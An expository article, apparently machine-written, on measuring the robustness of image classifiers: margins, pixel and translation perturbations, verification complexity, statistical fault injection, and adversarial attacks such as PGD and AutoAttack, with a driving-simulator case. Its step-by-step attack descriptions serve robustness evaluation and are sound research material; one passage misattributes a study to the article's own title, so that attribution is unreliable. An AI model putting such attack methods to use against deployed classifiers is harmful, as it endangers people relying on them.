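# Estimating the robustness of neural networks by testing with adversarial and translated inputs

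## What robustness means and how it can be checked

A neural network is robust to the degree that it keeps giving correct answers when its input changes in ways that should not matter. Most research on robustness concerns networks that classify images. Such a network may classify a photograph of a stop sign correctly but misclassify an altered copy that people cannot tell apart from the original. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) mentions that such errors can occur with a new camera lens, different lighting, the next frame of a video, or a deliberate attack.

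According to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024), ISO documents define robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances, including harsh environments, while most research considers only changes to the input. Even robustness in this narrower sense is hard to determine. Formal verification can sometimes do it by proving mathematically that a network has a stated property for every input in a set. More often, engineers test the network by deliberately disturbing its inputs, as fault injection disturbs a machine, and recording the failures.

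### Scores and margins

A classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values and computes a score for each possible class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Layers of nodes compute these scores. Each node takes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and applies a simple function to it, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

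The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. With $z_k(x)$ for the score of class $k$ on image $x$, and $y$ for the correct class,

$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x).$$

Suppose a network gives a handwritten 3 a score of 5.1 for "3", 4.6 for "8", and less for every other digit. The margin is 5.1 minus 4.6, or 0.5. If a change to the image moves those scores to 4.7 and 4.9, the margin falls to −0.2 and the network answers 8. A negative margin is therefore a failure. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) also counts a tie, where the margin is exactly zero, as a failure. It uses the same quantity with the sign reversed.

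Definitions of robustness differ in how they judge the network's answer on a disturbed image. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the correct label, while *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) compares it with the network's own answer on the original image. The results can differ only when the network gets the original wrong, because Zhao's definition can then count it as robust for repeating the mistake.

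### Which changes count

A perturbation is a change to an input that should not change the correct answer. A perturbation set $\Delta$ contains all the perturbations that a test or proof allows. Two examples will recur.

The first allows every pixel value to change by at most some small amount $\varepsilon$:

$$\Delta_\infty = \{\delta : |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i\}.$$

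This set is called the $\ell_\infty$ ball (read "l-infinity") of radius $\varepsilon$, because the $\ell_\infty$ norm of a perturbation is the size of its largest entry. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses $\varepsilon = 8/255$ for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Every value may then move up or down by up to eight steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Bastani and colleagues had allowed 20 steps on the same collection, so the choice of radius is partly convention.

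The other set consists of translations, which shift the whole image horizontally and vertically by at most a few pixels. With a limit of three pixels in each direction, there are 7 × 7 = 49 whole-pixel shifts, including the zero shift. The pixel ball is far larger, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and 17 possible changes to each give roughly $10^{3780}$ combinations. However, the pixel ball does not contain all the translations. Shifting a white stroke on a black background by one pixel changes the values along its edge by the full 255 steps, so a result about one set does not carry over to the other.

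Each set comes with an assumption about the correct label. For the pixel ball, the assumption is that changes of size $\varepsilon$ are too faint to alter what the picture shows; Croce and colleagues use thresholds that earlier researchers chose for this reason. For translations, it is that the content of a picture does not depend on its position in the frame. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) lists translation among the transformations that leave the label unchanged. This is reasonable for a cat in the middle of a photograph, but less so for an object that the shift pushes partly out of view, or for a task where the label depends on position, such as telling which lane a car is in.

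The assumption about pixel changes can also fail. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) tested this with 100 handwritten digits, altered within norm limits to try to change what a person would see but not the network's answer. People then labeled the digits, and some alterations did change the human label. When only a limited number of pixels had changed, a classifier built to resist perturbations agreed with people 38% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline classifier. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), forty people judged similar images, and the models more resistant to perturbation again tended to agree with humans less often. If the radius is too large, a robustness test therefore rewards networks for ignoring changes that alter the correct label.

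### Three questions about one image

Even with a fixed perturbation set, people mean at least three different things when they ask whether a network is robust on an image $x$.

*Does any failing perturbation exist?* In symbols, is it true that

$$\exists\, \delta \in \Delta : \; m(x + \delta) < 0\,?$$

For a translation, $x + \delta$ denotes the shifted image. Robustness is a yes-or-no property that depends only on the lowest margin in the set.

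Bastani and colleagues define a network's pointwise robustness on an image as the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which the network stops being robust on that image. This is the distance from the image to the closest perturbed version on which the network fails.

*What share of perturbations fail?* This needs one more ingredient, a perturbation distribution $D$, which is the probability rule for drawing perturbations from the set. The failure probability is then

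$$p(x) = \Pr_{\delta \sim D}\big[\, m(x + \delta) < 0 \,\big].$$

Probabilistic robustness, the quantity that Zhang and colleagues measure, is $1 - p(x)$.

The answers can rank two networks in opposite orders. Suppose two imaginary networks are tested on one image under the 49 shifts. Network A fails only when the image moves one pixel to the right. Network B fails on all 24 shifts that move the image by a full three pixels sideways, vertically or both, and on no others. Both networks have a failing shift, so the existence question does not distinguish them. By smallest failure, A looks worse because it fails at one pixel and B only at three. By share, B looks far worse because, if all 49 shifts are equally likely, A fails with probability 1/49, about 2%, and B with probability 24/49, about 49%. If the camera mount never shakes by more than one pixel, and the nine shifts that remain are equally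 likely, A's failure probability rises to 1/9 and B's falls to zero, even though neither network has changed.

For pixel perturbations, checking whether any failure exists can give a very different result from estimating the share of perturbations that fail. Casadio and colleagues trained small networks on pictures of clothing and of traffic signs, then checked whether the output stayed within a fixed distance of its original value everywhere in a ball around each image. The condition held for 100% of random draws from the ball. But for the networks with ordinary training, a verifier could establish it for only 0.5% of the clothing images and none of the traffic signs. Casadio and colleagues called the sampling figures deceptively high and left them out of the rest of their analysis. That is fair if the concern is an attacker, but the figures are still useful for estimating the share of perturbations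 that fail.

All three questions concern a single image. For a whole test set, the existence question corresponds to worst-case accuracy, the share of test images that the network gets right under every allowed perturbation. The failure probability is averaged over the test images.

### Three ways of answering

A completed proof rules out every failure in the perturbation set, but a proof attempt can end without a verdict. An adversarial attack searches the set for a perturbation that causes a failure. Finding one shows that the network is not robust to every perturbation in the set, but an attack that finds none may have missed one. Random sampling gives an estimate of the share of perturbations that cause failures if some of the samples fail. If none fail, it supports only a confidence bound, which is an upper limit on that share from a procedure that is right in, say, 95% of repetitions.

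The share of images with a completed proof is therefore a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and the share that survives an attack, called the accuracy under attack, is an upper bound. Mu and Lim (2025) point out in *Get Global Guarantees* that a substantial gap often remains between the two, and that ranking networks by accuracy under attack may not give their true order. The leading CIFAR-10 entry shown by Croce and colleagues had an accuracy of 92.23% on undisturbed images and 66.58% under their standard set of attacks. Another evaluation, which added one more attack, lowered the second figure to 66.56%, and the true worst-case accuracy may be lower still.

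Failures are also much easier to check than proofs, because anybody can run the network on the image that caused the failure. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the annual competition for verification tools builds this into its rules. A tool earns ten points for correctly reporting that a property holds or that it is violated, earns nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. If two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation has to produce a valid counterexample.

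### Why testing came to stand in for proof

One reason is the amount of computation verification can require. A ReLU node is either active, passing its value on, or inactive, giving zero. If the state of every node is fixed, the network reduces to linear formulas, which standard methods handle quickly. But $n$ nodes have up to $2^n$ combinations of states. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied prototype networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 ReLU nodes and so up to about $10^{90}$ combinations. It also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that finding a counterexample is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and no known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time.

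Later work showed that the problem remains hard under most of the obvious simplifications. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, revisited the original proof and showed that it is still hard with a single layer and simple specifications. Their expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also filled a gap in the original proof. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extended the result to one hidden layer with a single output, and *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) covers the case considered here, classification within an $\ell_\infty$ ball.

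Approximating the answer is also hard in general. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the smallest failing perturbation for a network of $n$ neurons, where size is the sum of the pixel changes. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, considered whether the hard cases depend on finely balanced weights that a little noise would disrupt. Heproved, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that when random noise is added to every weight, no exact verifier is fast on average for every starting network.

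These theorems are about the worst case, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to check. Katz and colleagues were able to prove useful properties of the aircraft networks because their method could ignore many of the nodes. They proved, for instance, that the system always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. The hardness also has little bearing on small perturbation sets. For 49 whole-pixel shifts, running the network 49 times gives an exact answer.

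For the pixel ball, though, verification is hard in practice as well as in theory. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports practical difficulty with networks of more than a few million neurons, and Ladner and colleagues still call verification an open problem in 2026. Faster verifiers replace the exact problem with a simpler approximation, but *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that they no longer guarantee a verdict. Croce and colleagues left such methods out of their ranking, reasoning that the methods often badly underestimate robustness and that attacks usually give a closer estimate.

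The other reason, which would hold even if proofs took little computation, is that exact verification does not measure how often a network fails. Webb and colleagues take the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Training one with no failing perturbation is almost certainly infeasible, so an exact verifier can be expected to find a counterexample. To decide whether the car is safe to sell, the manufacturer still needs to know how often failures occur and whether that rate is tolerable. The smallest failing perturbation gives little idea of how common failures are.

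Mu and Lim are less satisfied with this solution. To test whether the failure probability is below a tolerance, someone must choose the tolerance and, because a finite sample can't give a certain answer, a confidence level. Each choice needs a justification and makes the result harder to interpret. The complaint is fair, but an engineer with an acceptable level of risk in mind has to choose a tolerance anyway.

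Webb and colleagues accept that the case for measuring the share of perturbations that cause errors is weaker when there is an adversary. An attacker does not draw perturbations at random. Someone trying to get past a face-recognition login needs only one image that works, and such images may be so rare that random sampling would almost never produce one.

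## Perturbed inputs as injected faults

Computer engineers use fault injection to find out how a system behaves when part of it breaks. Real faults are usually too rare to wait for, so the engineers cause them. Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Fault injection for dependability validation*, injected physical faults into prototypes of fault-tolerant computers to test the mechanisms that were supposed to cope with them. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, describe such a test by four sets, whose initials give the scheme its name, FARM:

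- **F**, the faults that the engineers inject;
- **A**, the activation, meaning the work the system does while the fault is present;
- **R**, the readouts they record;
- **M**, the measures they compute from the other three.

The activation matters because a fault has no effect until the system uses the faulty part. For example, a wrong bit in a memory cell changes nothing if no program reads that cell. The main measure is coverage, the share of faults that the system handles properly. If it handles 140 of 150 injected faults, the estimated coverage is 93%.

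Arlat and colleagues distinguish two purposes of fault injection. In fault removal, engineers look for weaknesses in the protective mechanisms so that they can correct them. In fault forecasting, they estimate how well the mechanisms will work in operation.

### A test plan for one classifier

Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) applied the scheme to image classifiers in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*. The faults included noise, changes in brightness, badly corrupted images and adversarial inputs. In a robustness test, F is the set of perturbations together with a rule for choosing from it, and A is the collection of test images.

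Take ResNet-20, a small network that correctly classifies 91.7% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. A plan for it could look like this:

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Faults | All 49 whole-pixel shifts of up to three pixels; one adversarial attack with radius 8/255; 100 random draws per image from the same pixel ball |
| Activation | The 10,000 test images, none of which the network saw in training |
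| Readouts | For every run: the image, the perturbation, the predicted class and the margin |
| Measures | Worst-case accuracy and failure probability for the shifts; accuracy under attack and failure probability for the pixel changes |

The engineer begins with a "golden run", a run without faults, in which the network classifies 9,170 images correctly and 830 incorrectly. The shifts then take 490,000 runs, and the random draws take a million. The amount of computation the attack needs depends on how long it searches.

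Suppose 8,250 images stay correct under all 49 shifts, and 49,000 of the 490,000 runs are wrong. Worst-case accuracy for the shifts is then 82.5%, and the failure probability, averaged over the images with all shifts equally likely, is 10%. Without the golden run on the unshifted images, we could not tell that 830 of the 1,750 failing images were already misclassified before any shift. The margins are also worth keeping because they show which of the surviving images came close to failing.

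### Faults inside the network and faults in its input

Most fault injection for neural networks does not change the input. *TensorFI* (2020), a tool for networks written with the TensorFlow library, corrupts the results of operations inside the network, on the assumption that the input is correct. Other tools change the weights, or the activations, which are the values that nodes pass on to the next layer. A fault in a weight affects every image until somebody restores it, whereas a momentary fault in an activation affects a single run.

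The damage depends on which bit changes. Computers commonly store a weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the digits. If the weight is 0.5, flipping the last digit bit changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$.

A network given a perturbed input still computes exactly what its weights specify, so a wrong answer comes from what it learned in training, not from a fault inside the network. Error-correcting memory, which can repair a flipped bit, therefore doesn't help when a network misclassifies a shifted photograph.

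### How many faults to inject

Each of ResNet-20's 268,346 weights has 32 bits, and each bit can get stuck at 0 or at 1. That makes 17,174,144 possible faults. Statistical fault injection tests a random sample of them to estimate the share that cause wrong answers.

If a share $p$ of all $N$ faults cause failures and the engineer injects $n$ of them, the margin of error is

$$e = t\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\;\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}},$$

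where $t$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. The last factor falls to zero as the sample approaches the full list. Solving for $n$ gives the sample-size formula that Leveugle and colleagues proposed for integrated circuits in *Statistical Fault Injection* (2009):

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + e^2\,\dfrac{N-1}{t^2\,p(1-p)}}.$$

Nobody knows $p$ in advance, so the usual choice is 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence, $t^2p(1-p)$ is 1.664 and $e^2(N-1)$ is about 1,717. Dividing the second by the first and adding 1 gives about 1,033. Dividing 17,174,144 by that gives about 16,625 faults, less than 0.1% of the list.

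The required sample size barely depends on the number of possible faults. MobileNetV2, a larger network with 141,029,376 possible faults, needs a sample of 16,639, only 14 more than the smaller network. The same calculation works for random perturbations of an image. The pixel ball contains so many possible images that the population size $N$ drops out of the formula, leaving a sample size of 16,641.

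Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, warn against using such a sample to identify the most vulnerable layer or bit, as some researchers have done, because it estimates only the overall share of harmful faults. Only about 27 of the 16,625 faults fall in ResNet-20's first layer, so the margin of error for that layer alone could be as large as 25 percentage points.

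Their solution was to draw a separate sample for every bit position in every layer. With $p$ at 0.5 throughout, this would take 4.9 million faults, or 28% of all possible faults. They instead guessed $p$ for each bit position from the average change that a flip makes to the weights, assuming that larger changes cause more failures. This reduced the samples to 207,837 faults for ResNet-20 (1.21% of possible faults) and 778,951 for MobileNetV2 (0.55%).

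Ruospo and colleagues then checked the estimates by injecting every fault on both lists and running all 10,000 test images for each one. This took 37 days for one network and 54 for the other. Averaged over the layers, the margins were 0.08 and 0.008 percentage points, far below the planned limit of one point. But the guesses for $p$ still rest on a rule of thumb. If a guess is too low, the sample for that bit is too small, and the engineer has to notice this from the observed failures.

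*TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) reduces the sample further, because flipping the same bit can be harmless for one stored value and disastrous for another. The method divides the values in each layer into ranges within which a flip has a similar effect. It injects more faults into ranges that are common or hard to predict, then weights each range's failure rate by how often its values occur.

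For activations in ResNet8, a very small network, the new method needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, while the earlier method with guessed probabilities needed 740,354 injections and more than seven hours. An exhaustive test confirmed that the new estimates were more accurate. The largest saving, a factor of 72.1, was on a much bigger network where an exhaustive test wasn't feasible.

However, 28 of the 88 combinations of settings that Bires and colleagues tried on ResNet8 missed the one-point target, mostly because they concentrated the injections too sharply. The study also assumes single, independent bit flips and does not examine whether real hardware fails that way.

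### Failures rarer than the margin

A margin of one percentage point is of little use if failures are much rarer than 1%. In the exhaustive tests, 1.16% of faults were harmful for ResNet-20 and 1.11% for MobileNetV2. With a one-point margin, an estimate of 1.16% means the true share could be anywhere from 0.16% to 2.16%. If the true share were one in 200 for one network and one in 100,000 for another, a typical estimate for either would be compatible with zero, even though the first network's risk would be 500 times higher.

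The formula assumes the worst case, so a sample of 16,625 gives a smaller margin of error than planned when failures are uncommon. If the share of failures is 1.16%, the margin is about 0.2 points. But if it is one in 100,000, the sample will probably contain no failures. Putting $p = 0$ into the formula for $e$ then gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the engineer has proved the network never fails.

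Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, in *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore recommend smaller margins for safety-critical systems. Their method injects a first batch, uses the observed share of failures to plan the next, and stops once the margin is small enough. For ResNet-20 at 99% confidence, the numbers of faults were:

| Margin (percentage points) | Planned with $p = 0.5$ | Iterative method, average of ten trials |
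|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,625 | 980 |
| 0.1 | 1,517,100 | 69,959 |
| 0.01 | 15,567,517 | 5,255,416 |

Even the iterative method has to inject almost a third of all possible faults to reach the smallest margin.

### Adversarial examples as input faults

*Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor, 2018) treats adversarial examples as faults in a network's input, which it presents as a new perspective. An engineer who accepts this view would want to know how performance declines as many kinds of fault grow stronger, not only whether the network withstands one attack at one fixed radius.

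"Estimating the robustness of neural networks by testing with adversarial and translated inputs" tests two small networks on 1,000 images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. One network was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and the other without it. The faults include random noise, gradient-guided attacks, rotations of up to 30 degrees and smooth deformations that bend the image. Another test turns pure noise into images that the networks classify with full confidence.

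As well as accuracy, Galloway and colleagues measured mutual information, which is how much the network's answer $T$ reveals about the correct label $Y$:

$$I(T;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid T).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about the label before seeing the answer, and $H(Y \mid T)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The maximum for the SVHN test set is about 3.2 bits. On undisturbed images, the network with weight decay was 90% accurate and conveyed 2.50 bits, while the other was 94% accurate and conveyed 2.75 bits.

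Accuracy counts wrong answers but ignores their pattern. Suppose ten digits are equally common and two networks get every image wrong, so both have an accuracy of zero. The first always answers with the next digit up, so anybody who knows this can recover the correct label, and the mutual information between its answers and the correct labels is $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. The second picks at random among the nine wrong digits. Its answer rules out only one digit, so the mutual information is $\log_2(10/9)$, or 0.15 bits.

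The experiment produced both patterns. Strong attacks reduced accuracy to zero whatever their aim, but the information depended on the aim. When the attack pushed each digit towards the next one up, the information first fell and then climbed back to its maximum. The initial fall was smaller and more gradual for the network with weight decay, at about 0.50 bits compared with 0.75 for the other. Galloway and colleagues took this as a sign of greater robustness, even though that network had been less accurate on undisturbed images.

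They also concluded from the recovery that the altered images had become genuine examples of the new digit. The recovery alone does not establish this, because mutual information would recover in the same way if the attack consistently fooled the network with patterns that mean nothing to people. The images grown from noise suggest that this can happen, since digits were clearly visible in the images for the network with weight decay but mostly not in those for the other network. High mutual information shows that the errors are predictable, but that may not help someone who relies on the network's answers.

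Galloway and colleagues warn that translating an SVHN image can change its correct label. The label is the digit in the centre, but the image often shows parts of neighbouring digits. Moving the image a few pixels can bring one of these to the centre, and a translation test would then count the network's correct answer as an error.

### Fault rates and attack success

The comparison with hardware faults is weakest on frequency. Memory faults have physical causes, such as radiation and ageing, and engineers can measure how often they occur. Arlat and colleagues recommend sampling both the faults and the workload from those expected in operation. Even then, the results give only the chance of a failure if a fault occurs, so engineers must combine this with the rate of faults.

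Arlat and Moraes, in *Collecting, Analyzing and Archiving Results from Fault Injection Experiments*, show how much the rates can matter. In their example, engineers inject 150 faults into each of three modules, and the system detects 67%, 73% and 93% of them. The overall figure is 78%. But if 80% of real faults occur in the first module, 15% in the second and 5% in the third, the weighted figure is

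$$0.80 \times 67\% + 0.15 \times 73\% + 0.05 \times 93\% \approx 69\%.$$

Some input perturbations allow the same correction. An engineer can record how far a camera mount shakes, or how noisy the camera's sensor is in the dark, and weight the test results to match those measurements.

An adversarial attack has no comparable rate. If an attack succeeds on 40% of test images, the network will not necessarily fail 40% of the time, or even in 40% of real attacks, since a real attacker can choose an easy image and keep trying. The figure also depends on how thorough the search was, unlike the harm done by a stuck bit. If the test images are a random sample, the engineer can still compute a margin of error for the 40%, but it covers only the choice of images, not the attacker's behaviour.

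Attacks are better suited to fault removal, because a perturbation that makes the network fail reveals a weakness even if nobody knows how often that perturbation will occur. The perturbation still has to be plausible, a requirement that dependability engineers call fault representativeness. Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques*, argue that the practical way to judge representativeness is to compare the errors that injected faults produce, rather than the faults themselves. By that standard, an artificial blur could stand in for a dirty lens if both caused the network to make the same mistakes.

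### Wrong labels and harmful events

Even when the faults are well chosen, the verdict can depend on how the readout is interpreted. Arlat and Moraes describe a system that reports an error and then delivers a wrong result. One analyst may count this as a successful detection and another as a failure.

Ferreira and colleagues met a similar problem with safety monitors, which can reject a classifier's answer. A monitor that raises a false alarm about an ordinary image is wrong about the image, but it prevents a wrong answer if the classifier misclassified that image. The researchers scored the two outcomes separately. On 79 test datasets, the three monitors they tried were no more accurate than one that raised alarms at random.

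For a self-driving car, the outcome that matters is a collision and not a wrong label. Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022), in *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, tested a driving network in a simulated town. It turned each camera image into points for the car to follow. They altered the image at every step of the drive, using four attacks, and made 120 runs under each condition:

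| Condition | Runs completed | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96 | 19 |
| Spatial transformation (shift and rotation) | 97 | 18 |
| HopSkipJump | 62 | 56 |
| NewtonFool | 20 | 99 |
| Basic Iterative Method | 0 | 120 |

Under the Basic Iterative Method, which follows the network's gradients in small steps, the car immediately drove off the right side of the road. Under HopSkipJump, which uses only the network's outputs, the car generally kept to its route but steered unsteadily, ran 162 of 339 red lights and often crashed in bends. Counting wrong labels on separate photographs would not have shown how these errors build up over a drive. The good result for shifts and rotations is weak evidence of robustness, because the settings limited the attack to one shift and one rotation.

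Piazzesi and colleagues also injected faults inside the network. When they set one random neuron to a value between −1,000 and 1,000, the car completed 4 of 20 runs. When they set a random weight to a value in the same range, it completed 16 of 20. The collision counts can be used to compare the effects of internal and input faults, but not their likelihood on a real road. Altering the images would require breaking into the connection between camera and computer, which Piazzesi and colleagues consider very difficult at present.

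Many wrong labels do no harm. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, studied an automatic braking system that should keep a car at least two metres from any obstacle. They first analysed it with an imaginary classifier that is always right, then with one that is always wrong. The classifier's errors can matter in situations where the car stays safe with the first but not with the second, so they searched those situations for images that the real network misclassifies. One error they found was on a vehicle too far away to be a hazard. Another was on a nearby vehicle slightly on the wrong side of the road, and could bring the car too close to it.

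The method greatly reduces the searching needed, but it assumes that a classifier that is sometimes wrong is never more dangerous than one that is always wrong. That might not hold for a car that alternates between braking and accelerating as its classifier changes its answer. The results also depend on the whole vehicle. With weaker brakes or a higher speed, the distant obstacle could become dangerous, and the same network would need testing again.

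## Searching for the worst pixel perturbation

A pixel ball contains too many images to test them all, so an adversarial attack searches it for one that makes the network fail. Most attacks follow the gradient, which is the rate at which the network's output changes with each pixel value. Computing the gradient requires access to the network's weights, and an attack with this access is a white-box attack. A black-box attack uses only the network's outputs.

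### A linear example

Suppose an image has only three pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the margin depends on them through the weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2. The margin on the original image is 0.08, and each value may change by up to $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Then

$$m(x+\delta) = 0.08 + 0.5\,\delta_1 - 0.3\,\delta_2 + 0.2\,\delta_3.$$

To reduce the margin as much as possible, the attacker lowers the first and third values by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. These changes reduce the margin by 0.05, 0.02 and 0.03, or 0.10 in total. The worst-case margin is therefore 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.02, and the network fails.

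For any linear network with weights $w_i$, the lowest margin in the ball is $m(x) - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. The sign of each weight determines which way to change its input, so a single step finds this minimum exactly. Guessing is far less efficient even with three values, since a perturbation drawn uniformly from the ball makes this network fail only about once in 180 draws.

Tiny changes add up when an image has more pixels. If the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image had weights with an average size of 0.01, changing each value by 8/255 could lower the margin by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96.

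### Projected gradient descent

Real networks are nonlinear, so their gradient changes as the image changes, and the best direction at the original image may soon stop being a good one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) studies the version that became the usual test.

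The attack needs a single number to push upwards, called the loss. The common choice is cross-entropy,

$$L(x,y) = -\log p_y, \qquad p_y = \frac{e^{z_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Take the handwritten 3 with a score of 5.1 for "3" and 4.6 for "8", and ignore the other digits. The probability of "3" is 62% and the loss is 0.47. When the scores change to 4.7 and 4.9, the probability falls to 45% and the loss rises to 0.80.

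PGD works as follows:

1. Start from the original image or from a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel value.
3. Raise each value by a small step $\alpha$ if its gradient is positive, and lower it by $\alpha$ if its gradient is negative.
4. Project the result back into the ball. Any value more than $\varepsilon$ from the original returns to the limit, and any value darker than black or brighter than white returns to the valid range.
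5. Repeat from step 2, often for 20 to 100 rounds.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big).$$

The method has "descent" in its name because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.

In the linear example, if the search starts at the original image and uses a step of 0.03, the first three rounds lower the margin to 0.05, 0.02 and −0.01. The fourth round would bring the total change in each value to 0.12, but the projection limits it to 0.10, so the margin ends at −0.02, the exact minimum. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step of size $\varepsilon$. This also finds the minimum for a linear network, but on a real network it is usually weaker than taking several smaller steps.

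A search that only ever lowers the margin can get stuck at a local minimum. Suppose that brightening a certain pixel lowers the margin from 0.08 to 0.05 and no further, while darkening it first raises the margin to 0.10 and then takes it below zero near the edge of the ball. PGD starting from the original image brightens the pixel and misses the failure. A random starting point may already be past the 0.10 peak, so engineers run the attack several times from different points and keep the worst result.

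Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at widely separated points, but the losses there were very similar, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they accepted that isolated perturbations with higher loss might exist.

Restarts can matter more than this result suggests. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) describes a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy under attack fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when PGD took 100 steps. An outside evaluator added 1,000 random restarts and reduced the accuracy to 52.9%, but used only 1,000 test images, so the choice of images could account for up to about three points of the drop.

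### AutoAttack

A PGD result also depends on the step size and the loss, and a poor choice of either makes a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020) tried to remove these choices in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their variant, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$ and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the image with the highest loss so far.

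Cross-entropy can fail for a purely numerical reason. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 would not change any of its answers, but it would turn the gap of 0.5 between "3" and "8" into 500. The probability of "8" would then be about $10^{-217}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient becomes zero too, and PGD has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein therefore added another loss, the difference of logits ratio,

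$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{m(x)}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the third-highest score for the handwritten digit is 3.1, the loss is −0.5/2.0 = −0.25, with or without the multiplication.

The choice of loss can greatly change the measured robustness. One CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested was 93.52% accurate on unperturbed images. Auto-PGD lowered its accuracy to 89.48% with cross-entropy, and to zero with a version of the new loss that targets particular wrong classes.

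AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps;
- Auto-PGD with the new loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, which changes randomly chosen square patches and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 runs of the network.

An image counts as a failure if any of the four succeeds.

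The set of four attacks includes Square Attack because it does not use gradients, so it can still find failures when the gradient is useless. On most CIFAR-10 networks it is the weakest of the four. However, on one network with an unusual activation function, FAB found no failures, the two versions of Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. Together, the four attacks reduced accuracy to 18.50%, because an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack.

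Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that use no randomness. For all but one, it found a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The accuracy of the network of Mądry and colleagues fell by only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, so their conjecture about PGD was fairly accurate for this network. They had used adversarial training, which means training a network on images that an attack has perturbed. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

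The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ dates from ICML 2024. It is 93.68% accurate on undisturbed images and 73.71% accurate under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. The ordinarily trained network in the same ranking is 94.78% accurate on undisturbed images and 0.0% accurate under attack.

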